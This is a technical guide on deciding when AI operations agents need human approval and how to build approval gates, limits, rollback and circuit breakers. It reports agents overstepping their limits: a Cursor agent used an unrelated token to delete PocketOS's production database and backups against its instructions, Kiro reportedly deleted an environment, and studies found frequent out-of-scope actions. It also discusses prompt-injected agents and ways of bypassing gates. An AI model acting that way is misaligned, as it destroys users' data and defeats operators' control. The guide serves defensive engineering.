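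The formula also assesses each proposal separately, but agents that share a model can make the same mistake in many places. If 200 services use the same agent and it misreads a new log format, 200 bad proposals may arrive on the same morning. The damage could be more than 200 times that of one bad change, because the services that normally take over from a failed one have failed too. The team should treat such a batch as one change with a very large blast radius. A graph that misled the agent can also mislead reviewers.

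A team that estimates p for single commands will also miss harm that builds up over several steps, so p should cover the whole repair. In *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in realistic projects, an average of 21% of runs caused harm through a sequence of individually plausible actions.

Estimates of H can be too high or too low. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found that nearly 60% of reported coding-agent failures did high or critical damage, but people are more likely to report a lost database than a failed restart. A company may underestimate H by counting only its own losses. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent working on a staging task deleted the production database and its backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the software. H should include such losses to customers, even if the company would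 never have to compensate them.

### Sorting changes by four questions

Most teams won't estimate six numbers for every type of change, but they can sort changes with four questions. The first two concern H, the third concerns k × D, and the fourth concerns p.

1. Could a wrong change destroy or expose something important for good? If so, require approval however urgent the change is. A tested rollback counts as protection only if it restores the data as well as the settings.
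2. How much would it affect before someone noticed and undid it? Require approval if the change reaches a system that many services share, unless the agent can try it on a small part first.
3. What does each minute of waiting cost? If the answer is almost nothing, approval is cheap, and the main reason to skip it is to save reviewers' attention. If waiting is expensive, allow autonomous mode for changes that pass the first two questions, and page an approver immediately for the rest.
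4. Has the agent made this type of change on this service before, in similar conditions? If not, require approval until it has a track record.

The team should answer these questions itself, because agents may not become more careful as the stakes rise. Ji and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in a contained setting and in a shared or production one, and the agents acted in 65.5% and 64.0% of runs, respectively. Agents exceeded the intended scope most often on shared systems. They did so in 60% of runs involving deployment and traffic and 77% of runs involving infrastructure and capacity, compared with at most 38% in other areas.

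Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a formula from reversibility and blast radius. Their system first simulates a change to estimate its blast radius B, based on how much traffic the affected services carry and how likely each is to slow down or fail. It then calculates

score = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the fixes it is considering, and r is a reversibility rating from 0 to 1. The system makes a change without approval if the score is at least 0.6. A configuration rollback has an r of 0.90 and a restart has 0.10, since a restart can lose users' sessions and nobody can restore them.

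Raising the required score from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm rate from 12% to below 2%. It also raised the share of changes sent to a person from 5% to 80% and lowered the recovery rate from 94% to 65%. These results come from five types of fault on one test application, with a GPT-4-level model.

The formula has two weaknesses that a team should avoid copying. A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, so it never needs approval, even if it would affect every customer. B_max comes from the current list of fixes, so a restart that would disrupt almost nothing can fail the test if the alternatives would disrupt even less. The blast radius needs an absolute limit, such as a number of users.

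### Six common changes

The table applies the break-even formula to six types of change, with the rollback split into two cases. All the numbers are invented. The catch rate is 50%, a review costs $10, and approval takes ten minutes. The first four rows assume an outage that costs $50 a minute, as in the checkout incident, and the last three assume no outage.

| Change | p | H | Harm prevented per approval | Cost of approval | Suggested mode |
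|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of ten copies of a service | 2% | $500 | $5 | $510 | Autonomous |
| Scale up within a budget | 5% | $200 | $5 | $510 | Autonomous |
| Release rollback, database layout unchanged | 2% | $5,000 | $50 | $510 | Autonomous |
| Release rollback, database layout changed | 30% | $100,000 | $15,000 | $510 | Approval-gated |
| Firewall edit | 3% | $200,000 | $3,000 | $10 | Approval-gated |
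| Schema migration | 3% | $100,000 | $1,500 | $10 | Approval-gated |
| Deletion | 1% | $500,000 | $2,500 | $10 | Approval-gated |

The last three would need approval even during the $50-a-minute outage, since the harm prevented is still well above $510.

A restart is safe to automate when other copies can handle the traffic and the process holds no important data. Restarting a database, or every copy at once, should require approval. In the memory-leak test by Cai and colleagues, an unchecked agent's restarts caused failures in three other services.

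Scaling up is easy to reverse, but it can be expensive and can hide the real fault, as with the broken cache. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* counted 48 incidents of direct financial loss, mostly because agents had provisioned too many resources. A spending limit addresses this better than having a person approve each server. The agent should also report the change as temporary so that someone looks for the cause. Scaling up should need approval if the extra servers would all connect to a database that is already overloaded.

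An AI agent can roll back a release without approval if the release didn't change the database layout, which software can often check. If the release did change it, or the agent can't tell, an engineer should decide. The approval request should state which of these two cases applies.

An engineer can reverse a firewall edit in seconds but can't undo the theft of data while the firewall was open. A mistaken block can also cut off customers, or the engineers who need to remove it. Most firewall edits should therefore need approval. One reasonable exception is a block on a single address that is attacking the service, if the block expires automatically and the agent can't block the company's own addresses.

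A schema migration changes how a database organises its records. Some migrations only add an empty column, which is usually easy to undo, while others merge or remove columns and lose information. Even a migration that looks harmless can lock a large table and stop customers from ordering. Migrations are rarely an urgent fix for an incident, so waiting for approval does little harm. The reviewer should see the result of a trial on a copy of the data.

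Deletion should need approval unless the system can recreate what the agent removes, such as temporary files or cached pages. The approval request should name the exact items, because a request to delete "old backups" leaves the agent to decide which ones are old. For data that exists nowhere else, the team may prefer advisory mode, which AWS Ops Agent enforces for storage buckets and database tables.

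### When law or audit rules require approval

Some organisations must have changes approved even when the formula shows that approval isn't worthwhile. A common reason is separation of duties, the audit principle that whoever requests or makes a change should not also approve it. It is meant to prevent fraud and concealed mistakes as well as outages.

For most financial firms in the EU, the principle is law under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed requirements. Its *Article 17*, as reproduced by Advisera, covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings, and requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them.

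An agent that proposes and carries out a change therefore can't also approve it. An engineer's approval may not be enough either. In AWS Ops Agent, the operator who asks for a fix can also approve it, so a bank may need a second person or a separate change-management system. The regulation doesn't require a person to approve each restart. A firm could ask its compliance team and supervisor whether an independent function may approve a narrow type of change in advance. Firms need procedures for assessing and approving emergency changes after they are made, so a bank may not have to leave a service down while it looks for an approver.

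The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure. The Act describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the safety of people and property. An agent that controls fire protection in a data centre could therefore qualify, while one that rolls back a shop's checkout release probably would not. An operator of critical infrastructure should get legal advice before relying on that distinction.

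For systems that do qualify, Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. It does not generally require a person to approve each action, so autonomous mode could comply if the oversight is effective. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators should confirm the date in the current text of the Act.

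## Building an approval gate that covers every change it should

Once a team decides that a type of change needs approval, it has to make sure no such change can run unapproved. An approval button in the agent's chat window isn't enough if the agent can make the same change another way, such as by sending a command directly to the cloud provider. The change that runs must also be the one the reviewer approved.

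*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a gate for agents that manage a Kubernetes cluster. Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, for example through prompt injection, so no protection relies only on the model behaving well. The gate is a reference architecture, and the paper gives no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much delay it adds.

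### From proposal to decision

The agent in this design has no credentials for the cluster and no network connection to it. It sends each request to a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks requests against the team's rules and passes permitted ones to a tool server, which holds the credentials. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) separates proposing a change from executing it in the same way. It also requires a structured request that gives the target, the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and the rollback.

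The request must specify an exact action, such as "replace version 42 of the production checkout with version 41". A request to "fix the checkout" would let the agent choose what to change. The gateway checks the command's arguments as well as the type of action, because scaling a service to five copies may be routine, but scaling it to zero shuts it down. Narasimha's sample rules allow reads, require approval for production restarts, and block scaling anything to zero. They also block any request that no rule covers, so a newly connected tool can't do anything until someone writes a rule for it.

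Next, the system previews the change. Narasimha's gateway shows the approver the result of a dry run, in which Kubernetes works out the new settings without applying them. For the checkout rollback, a dry run would show version 41 replacing version 42. It would not show that version 41 can't read the new orders, because that fault appears only when that version runs.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a stronger preview for shell commands. The system runs the command first, reports the effects to the approver (here, an AI model), and keeps the result only if the approver allows it. The approver's instructions warn that a command may set something up to run later, and that a lack of visible network activity doesn't prove the command is safe. This approach works for file changes that the system can discard. Nobody can take back an email or a customer's payment, so an operations agent would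 need a realistic copy of the service to preview those actions.

The request then goes to someone who is entitled to approve it and knows enough to judge it. Software can check entitlement. In Narasimha's design, the tool servers check the identities of both the agent and the person it is working for, and allow only what both may do, so a junior employee can't use the agent to restart a service that she couldn't restart herself. Knowledge is harder to check. The best person to approve the checkout rollback may be the database engineer who knows about the new layout, so the gate should choose approvers by the affected service as well as by their administrator rights.

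### From approval to execution

Narasimha's gateway ties each approval to one call with a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's name and its arguments. If the agent changes the target after the engineer approves the call, the hash no longer matches and the approval no longer applies. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gets a similar result by saving the whole call when the agent submits it and running the saved copy after approval.

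A hash protects only the text of the call. If the agent asks to deploy "the version labelled stable" and someone moves the label, the same text will deploy a different version. The request should therefore give the version's fixed identifier.

Each approval in Narasimha's design also expires. A hash and an expiry time alone would still let the agent run the same restart twice before the deadline. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that prevents this by making each approval valid for only one execution. It marks the approval as used before the change starts, and the approval stays used even if the system crashes partway through.

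Conditions can change while a request waits for approval, for example if the database team starts moving orders to another server. In *Faramesh* (2026), the system records a person's approval, then evaluates the action again under the current rules and conditions before deciding whether to authorise execution. EffectMatch likewise rejects an approval if the relevant facts have changed. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a company approves marking an invoice as paid, then blocks the vendor before the update runs.

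The team has to decide which facts must still be true for an approval to remain valid. If any change in the system cancelled an approval, no approval would last in a busy system. For the rollback, the gate could check that version 42 is still running, that pages are still slow and that nobody has started another change to the checkout or its database. If one of these checks fails, the engineer should get a new request that shows what changed.

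The last check happens at the Kubernetes API server, the component that receives every request to change the cluster. Narasimha's sample rule for the server stops agents from deleting workloads, scaling them to zero or altering the cluster's control components. The rule applies even if an agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway.

Teams would need to change this rule before using it. As printed, it applies only to the agents' own accounts, but the tool servers make changes under separate accounts. Narasimha says in the list of components that the rules should cover both. The rule also leaves out the storage volumes that hold data for the two kinds of workload it protects.

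More importantly, the rule doesn't check whether anyone approved the change. Someone who stole a tool server's credential could still restart a production service without approval. Issuing credentials only after approval and only for the approved change, as AWS Ops Agent does, closes this gap.

### Checking and recording the result

A reply of "success" shows that a command ran, but not everything it changed. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the database marks an invoice as paid, and one of its automatic rules also creates a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch holds database changes provisionally, compares them with the approved ones, and cancels them all if they differ. On 12 business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each repeated three times.

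The researchers chose those faults, and databases are unusually convenient because they can hold a change before making it permanent. A restart or firewall edit takes effect at once, so the gate can only check afterwards whether the result matches what was approved and alert someone if it doesn't.

Sometimes the gate can't confirm whether a change happened. If the connection drops just after it sends a restart command, the service may or may not have restarted, and sending the command again could interrupt customers a second time. EffectMatch classes such cases as "indeterminate" and stops any later steps that depend on the result. An operations gate should do the same until it has checked the system's state. It should also check whether the change fixed the original problem, since a rollback can succeed without making slow pages any faster.

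Narasimha links every step in a single record, from the first alert through the agent's calls and the approval to the entry in the API server's audit log. The agent should not be able to edit this record, because an attacker who controls the agent could then hide what it did.

### Different rules for each environment

The table shows the levels of autonomy that Narasimha recommends for development, staging and production systems.

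| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change through a pull request or dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the pull request |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

These rules are easy to apply but crude. They require approval to restart one of ten copies of a production service, even though the break-even example showed that this approval would cost far more than it saved. A team could start with this table and add exceptions for narrow types of change.

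The table also works only if the gate identifies the environment correctly. Narasimha's sample rules classify a system as production if its name begins with "prod-". If a team used those rules and followed the table in letting all other changes through, changes to a production service called "payments" would not need approval. It is safer to mark test systems explicitly and treat everything else as production. The agent should not be able to change the marks.

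### What the approver needs to see

Bilal and colleagues recommend that people review a fixed bundle of information instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the proposed diff, the conditions for running it, the checks already completed, a staged release plan, rollback triggers and steps, and links to the evidence. A request should also list the alternatives the agent considered. The table uses invented details to show what a good request for the checkout rollback might contain.

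| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Checkout service, production, all ten copies |
| Exact change | Replace version 42 with version 41, one copy at a time |
| Evidence | Pages slowed from 0.3 to 4 seconds within six minutes of the 14:00 release; links to the graph and the log search |
| What the agent doesn't know | Whether version 42 changed the database layout, because the agent can't read the migration records |
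| Expected effect | Pages load in under half a second within five minutes |
| Way back | Restore version 42, which takes three minutes but won't repair any orders that version 41 damages |
| Alternatives | Switch off the feature that sends the extra queries, which is slower to do but leaves the database alone |
| Expiry | 14:35, or as soon as anyone changes the checkout or its database |

An engineer who reads the fourth row knows what to check before approving. Hossain and colleagues also recommend showing where evidence is missing. Their monitoring software labels an action as allowed, violation or unknown, so it never treats missing information as a sign of safety.

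The facts in an approval request should come from the system's own records wherever possible, since an attacker who controls the agent could make it write a persuasive false explanation. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the calls an agent actually makes and ignores the agent's description of them. In a test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 steps that would have broken the user's restrictions, so a reviewer who relied on it alone would get no warning about roughly one in ten. The approval screen should keep the agent's reasoning separate from the recorded facts.

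The approver also needs a quick way to check each claim. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes how the team behind Kiro uses an agent to triage alerts about its own service. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and every claim it posts links to the query that produced it, so engineers can check it. One Sunday, an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m., and less than 14 minutes later the agent had posted a diagnosis, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommendation. The engineer on call replied with a single sentence, which doesn't show whether anyone opened the links.

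Each piece of evidence needs a source and a date. An engineer who can see that a recommendation depends on a three-year-old page has a reason to check it. According to an Amazon blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), one incident in the company's retail business began when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Tests written by the agent are weaker evidence than they seem. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked code reviewers what would be enough evidence to approve a pull request. For code written by people, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41.0%), followed by the ability to reason through all the critical cases (28.5%). For AI-written code, reviewers' answers shifted towards their own reasoning, and some complained of superficial AI-generated tests.

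A neat presentation can hide a lack of checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a diff that is easy to approve can look much like one that someone has verified. The approval request should list who or what ran each check, and checks the agent can't alter should count for more.

### Approving actions, plans and pull requests

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 commercial systems and found that most of those that ask for approval do so for single commands or calls. Academic designs more often ask for approval of a whole plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval twice, first of its plan and later of the pull request.

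| Unit of approval | What the approver can judge | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | One exact command and its target | Misses harm that builds up over several steps, and creates many requests | An isolated risky change, such as a deletion |
| Whole plan | The purpose of a repair and the order of its steps | Later steps depend on results that nobody has seen yet | A repair with several connected steps |
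| Pull request | The exact edit, with test results | Covers only changes made through the repository, and takes time during an outage | Planned changes and lasting fixes |

Figures from Claude Code suggest that people are more willing to reject plans, which is an advantage of using them. But a plan written in ordinary language can't authorise an exact action. An approver might think "Restore the checkout" is harmless without realising that the agent will also restart the database. Each step should therefore include the exact command if the agent already knows it, and the gate should compare every call with the approved steps.

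Teams that define their infrastructure in code can review a precise preview of each change as well as the pull request. With HashiCorp's Terraform, engineers write text files that describe the infrastructure they want. Terraform then calculates a plan, which lists what it would create, alter or destroy, and makes the changes in a separate "apply" step. Between the two steps, HashiCorp's managed service checks the plan against the customer's rules, and an agent without special permissions can't override a mandatory rule. The infrastructure may change after a colleague has reviewed the pull request, so the final approval should cover the plan that is about to run.

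An agent sometimes has to depart from an approved plan. Suppose an engineer has approved restoring version 41 and then checking that customers can pay, but the agent finds that someone has deleted version 41 from storage. Version 40 is available, and the agent may regard restoring it as the same repair, but version 40 could lack a security fix or read less of the data than version 41.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests reusing an approval within explicit limits and asking separately for anything beyond them. For the rollback, the limits could be one service, one named version, two attempts and a deadline of 14:35. The agent could retry a failed download without asking, but would need new approval for version 40. The new request should show which steps have already run, because the engineer is now making a decision about a partly repaired system. The plan should also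 mark the points where the agent can safely stop and wait.

When several agents work on the same incident, they must share these limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two agents that each have permission to buy one item for a task that needs only one, so together they can buy two. In operations, two agents that are each allowed to restart one copy of a service could take down both copies at once.

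Some repairs need investigation before anyone can write a useful plan. The same work proposes approving limited exploration first and the plan afterwards. For instance, an agent could get permission to run a slow diagnostic query on a spare copy of the database, but not to change the original.

### Rejected and unanswered requests

When an approver rejects an action, the agent needs to know why. *Agent-First Tool API* returns the approver's reason to the agent. In *Shall We Approve?*, the system also tells the agent to find a safer alternative and not to retry the same operation in a different form. A good gate would enforce the ban on retries by recognising the same operation when it comes back in another form. If an engineer rejects deleting a folder, the agent should not get a fresh request through by proposing to delete each file in it.

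If nobody answers an approval request, the change should not run. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) allows the request to be either ended or kept on hold after a timeout. Ending it is usually better during an incident, because the evidence quickly goes out of date. An engineer who wakes at 7:00 and approves a rollback proposed at 2:00 may be trying to fix a fault that no longer exists. If the problem persists, the agent can submit a new request with current evidence.

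If the first approver doesn't respond, the gate should contact someone else before the request expires. A team might page the engineer on call immediately, a backup after five minutes and the service's owner after ten. All three need permission to approve the change, and the team should check that the contacts belong to different people and aren't one person's phone, laptop and email.

In *Agent-First Tool API*, an agent waiting for approval can work on other tasks or plan alternatives, and the system notifies it when a decision arrives. While it waits, an operations agent should only read data or make changes that it could already make without approval. For example, it could add servers within its budget to keep the checkout usable, but it should not look for a way to get the rollback's effect without approval.

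The gate can also fail. Narasimha's sample rule makes Kubernetes reject a change if it can't evaluate the rule, which is the safe choice for an agent. The team then needs an emergency route for people, with separate credentials that the agent can't access and an alert whenever someone uses them.

### The Kiro incident at AWS

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers let the AI tool Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025, according to a Reuters article carried by The Standard. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

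Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access rights, and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the event was extremely limited and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for analysing AWS spending, in one region. It denies that a second event affected AWS. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out. After the interruption, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

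Both accounts point to missing controls outside the agent. The role's permissions were too broad, and peer review was not yet mandatory. The Financial Times' sources, cited in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said that the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but that their output didn't go through the usual approval.

Kiro already had an approval prompt, which an AWS spokesperson told TechRadar appears before any action by default, though users configure which actions Kiro can take. The engineers may have allowed the deletion in advance or approved it at the time; the published accounts don't show which. Another prompt to the same engineers would probably have added little, because they had already chosen to let Kiro handle the problem. If the production account had required a second person's approval, that would have been more likely to stop the deletion,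 and the requirement would also have applied to an engineer who typed the same deletion by hand.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent working in Cursor, a coding tool, deleted PocketOS's production database. According to the founder's post, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent tried to fix a credential problem in staging by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletion of production data. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the request deleted the backups along with the database.

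Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), so earlier reports of a permanent loss, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, are out of date. Abdelwahab confirms that the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately, although Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the same action.

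The token was the other weak point. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion even with no one watching. The agent's written instructions, which forbade destructive actions without an explicit request, did not prevent it.

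An approval prompt in Cursor might have helped if it had appeared and Crane had read it carefully. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and a prompt that repeated the agent's assumption that the deletion would affect only staging could have made it look safe. To judge the deletion, Crane would have needed to see that the volume held the production database and that its backups would be deleted too. Railway had that information, so its API was the best place for the gate.

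Crane asks for confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message or email. An API prompt like "type DELETE to confirm" would not have been enough by itself, because the agent could have typed the word.

Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions made in the dashboard. The delay protects against deleting a volume, but not against every way of destroying the data on it. A customer who had lost data through a command inside the database later asked for the same kind of recovery in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards had covered volume deletions. A gate for deletions therefore has to cover database commands as well as the provider's API.

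### Tests to run before relying on a gate

A team should run these tests on a disposable copy of its system, using the agent's real permissions. It should repeat them whenever it connects a new tool, changes a credential or edits the gate's rules.

1. List every route to the change, including the agent's tools, the command line, the provider's API, direct database connections and the deployment pipeline. Try the change through each one without approval. Every attempt should fail.
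2. Search the files, settings and logs that the agent can read for credentials. Try any that turn up, even if their names suggest a harmless purpose.
3. Approve a request, then change one argument before it runs. Repeat the test with a version label that points somewhere new. The gate should refuse both.
4. Use one approval twice, then try another after its expiry time.
5. Approve a rollback, then start a conflicting database change. The gate should stop and ask again.
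6. Try to approve a request as the agent, as the person who asked for the change (if the team requires a second person), and as someone with no rights over the affected service.
7. Leave a request unanswered overnight. Check that the gate pages the backup and that the change never runs.
8. Reject a request and watch what the agent does next. It should not get the same result by splitting the change up or using another tool.
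9. Give the agent an approved plan that will fail halfway. It should stop at a safe point and ask before it leaves the plan's limits.
10. Cut the connection just after a change begins. The gate should find out what happened before it retries anything.
11. Run a change with a hidden side effect, such as a database rule that writes an extra record. Check that someone gets an alert.
12. Switch off the gateway. The agent should lose its ability to make gated changes, while engineers can still use the emergency route.
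13. Ask the agent to edit the gate's rules, widen its own permissions or relabel a production system as a test system.
14. Show an engineer a request for a staging deletion whose target is really in production. If she can't tell from the request, the gate needs a better preview.

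## Limits, rollback and automated review for autonomous changes

In autonomous mode, software has to do the approver's work. Before a change, it must block actions the team would never accept. Afterwards, it must detect any harm, reverse it if possible, and alert a person if the agent isn't helping. The table shows hypothetical settings for the checkout rollback, assuming the 14:00 release didn't change the database layout.

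| Control | Setting for the checkout rollback |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Restore the previous version, only if the database layout is the same |
| Rate and scope limits | One rollback per release, with at most two of the ten copies out of service at once |
| Trial | One copy for five minutes |
| Health checks | Bring back the new version if payments fail or pages stay slow |
| Circuit breaker | After one failed rollback, make no more changes and page the engineer |

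### Permitted actions and limits

A fixed list of permitted actions names each change the agent may make and the values it may use. The agent can't add to the list. The list protects little if an entry is too broad, since an agent allowed to run any Python script can do whatever a script can do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, therefore drops permissions that users granted earlier if they allow any shell command or any script. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

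Even an agent limited to a narrow list of permitted actions can do harm. Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database the service depends on. Each restart is permitted but makes the incident worse. Narasimha considers runaway loops like this the most likely harm in practice, because they don't require an attacker.

Rate limits cap the damage from such a loop. Suppose a bad restart costs at most $500 and the agent may restart two copies an hour. Over eight hours without supervision, the damage is at most 16 × $500 = $8,000. At one restart a minute, it could reach $240,000.

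This calculation assumes that the harms add up. Restarting the last two working copies together would do far more harm than two separate restarts, so the team also needs a scope limit, such as a minimum number of healthy copies. The limits should apply to the combined actions of all agents, because 200 agents allowed two restarts an hour each could make 400 restarts an hour. A strict limit will sometimes block a good repair, for example when a network fault leaves 50 services that need restarting. The agent should then ask a person to raise the limit.

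### Trials and health checks

A canary trial applies a change to a small part of the system first. If the agent restores the old version on one checkout copy out of ten, a mistake affects about a tenth of customers. At $50 a minute, a five-minute trial adds at most $250 to the cost of the outage, compared with $650 for the 13 minutes that human approval took.

Short trials are best at catching faults that appear often. Suppose a change breaks 1% of requests and the trial copy handles ten requests a minute. In five minutes it handles 50, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the trial needs about 300 requests, which takes half an hour. A trial also offers less protection if all the copies share a database, because the trial copy can damage records that the others use.

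An autonomous tool then uses health checks to determine whether to keep the change. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system of the same name in which language-model agents repair cloud services without human approval. After each attempt, STRATUS checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether the system's components are running normally. In one test, a service was running the wrong program. All its pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs applications, looked healthy, so a check of the pods alone would have passed, but 115 of 117 simulated requests failed. STRATUS investigated further and replaced the program, and the next 120 requests all succeeded.

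Automatic rollback reverses a change when a check fails, without waiting for a person. The team has to decide beforehand which measurements to check, what values trigger a rollback and how long to keep watching. Faults that no check measures won't trigger one. If the 14:00 release had changed the database layout after all, restoring version 41 might make pages fast again and clear the alert while the old code damaged new orders.

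The agent also needs to know whether its change took effect. *UndoBench* (2026) tests how agents recover from faults partway through a task, using 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios. In the paper's example, a payment provider charges a customer but its reply gets lost, so a retry could charge the customer twice. The benchmark measures recovery separately from the ability to do the task when nothing goes wrong. A team should do the same, because an agent that has completed 50 rollbacks on a working network may still mishandle one if the connection drops halfway through.

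### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops an agent from making changes after a specified pattern of problems and hands the incident to a person. Narasimha's design has three triggers: repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated rejections under the gate's rules, and a change that doesn't improve the measurement that started the repair. For the agent that keeps restarting a service, the third trigger would stop the loop after one restart.

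A circuit breaker that counts failures separately for each service can miss a loop that moves between services. If it allows two failed repairs per service, an agent can unsuccessfully restart the checkout, the shopping cart and the payment service twice each without tripping it. The team should also count failures across the whole incident. When the breaker trips, it should withdraw the agent's permission to make changes, since an agent that misjudged the repair may also misjudge an instruction to stop.

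An engineer who takes over from the agent gets a system it has already changed, often at a worse moment than if she had been there from the start. The air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods had the same difficulty intervening late. The page to the engineer should list every change the agent made, which ones it reversed, and which ones it left unfinished. Someone still has to be on call, so autonomous mode wakes engineers less often but doesn't remove the need for them.

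Narasimha also recommends a kill switch that a person can use at any time. The team rehearses using it, and a single action revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions, cuts its network access and shuts it down.

### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

STRATUS has four agents. Two, which have read-only access, detect and diagnose faults. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them. Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and each change goes onto a stack with a saved copy of the settings it altered.

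If the repair fails, the undo agent reverses the changes in the stack from newest to oldest. For example, if the repair agent edited a service's settings twice and then deleted a pod, the undo agent restores the pod, then the settings from before the second edit, then the settings from before the first. It follows the stack without making judgements. Kubernetes suits this method because engineers declare the state they want and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match, so the undo agent mostly has to restore an earlier declaration.

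STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by comparing a severity score before and after it:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed, for example), and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive and set how much each counts. A complete outage has an infinite score. If the score is higher after the repair than before, the undo agent reverses the repair; otherwise the repair stays.

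Chen and colleagues use this rule to prove that the agents never leave the system worse than they found it. Once each repair has been kept or reversed, the score is no higher than when the incident began. A repair that is kept can't have raised the score, a reversed repair returns it to its earlier value, and reading logs doesn't change it. In one of their examples, a repair with a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

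The proof depends on three assumptions. Only one agent may change the system at a time, undoing a repair must restore the earlier state exactly, and each repair must have a limited number of commands. STRATUS enforces the first with a lock, but the lock applies only to its own agents. If an engineer edits the same service during a repair, the undo agent could erase her edit. The proof also doesn't account for changes that happen on their own. For example, an overloaded database can get worse while an agent is only reading its logs, which would push the score above b.

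The proof covers only the states before and after each repair, but customers also experience the states in between. In the example with the faulty image, the service at its worst was twice as bad as when the repair began. The score also depends on what the monitors measure. A checkout rollback that cleared the alert but damaged orders would lower the score, so STRATUS would keep it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system.

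STRATUS was tested on two benchmarks that inject faults into running test systems. The table shows the share of repair problems each version solved with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69% | 50% |
| Retries without undoing failed repairs | 23% | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15% | 11% |
| Best competing agent | 46% | 9% |

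Undoing failed repairs raised the number of solved problems on AIOpsLab from three to nine, but made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 ITBench problems, restarting the affected pods cleared the alerts because it removed the injected faults. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. The evidence for undo therefore comes from 13 AIOpsLab problems and an old model. A current model might choose the right repair first more often and have less to undo.

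The scores also count only successful repairs, so they don't measure how often failed attempts left the system no worse. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times on more than 30%. On a live service, customers could notice each attempt.

### Changes that nobody can undo

STRATUS rejects any action it cannot reverse, such as deleting a namespace, which is a whole section of a Kubernetes cluster. It replaces some other actions with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

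Whether an action counts as reversible depends on which losses matter. STRATUS treats deleting a pod as reversible, because Kubernetes can start another one. Cai and colleagues rated a restart only 0.10 out of 1 for reversibility. Both judgments are reasonable, since a new pod restores the service but not what the old one held in memory, such as a half-filled shopping basket.

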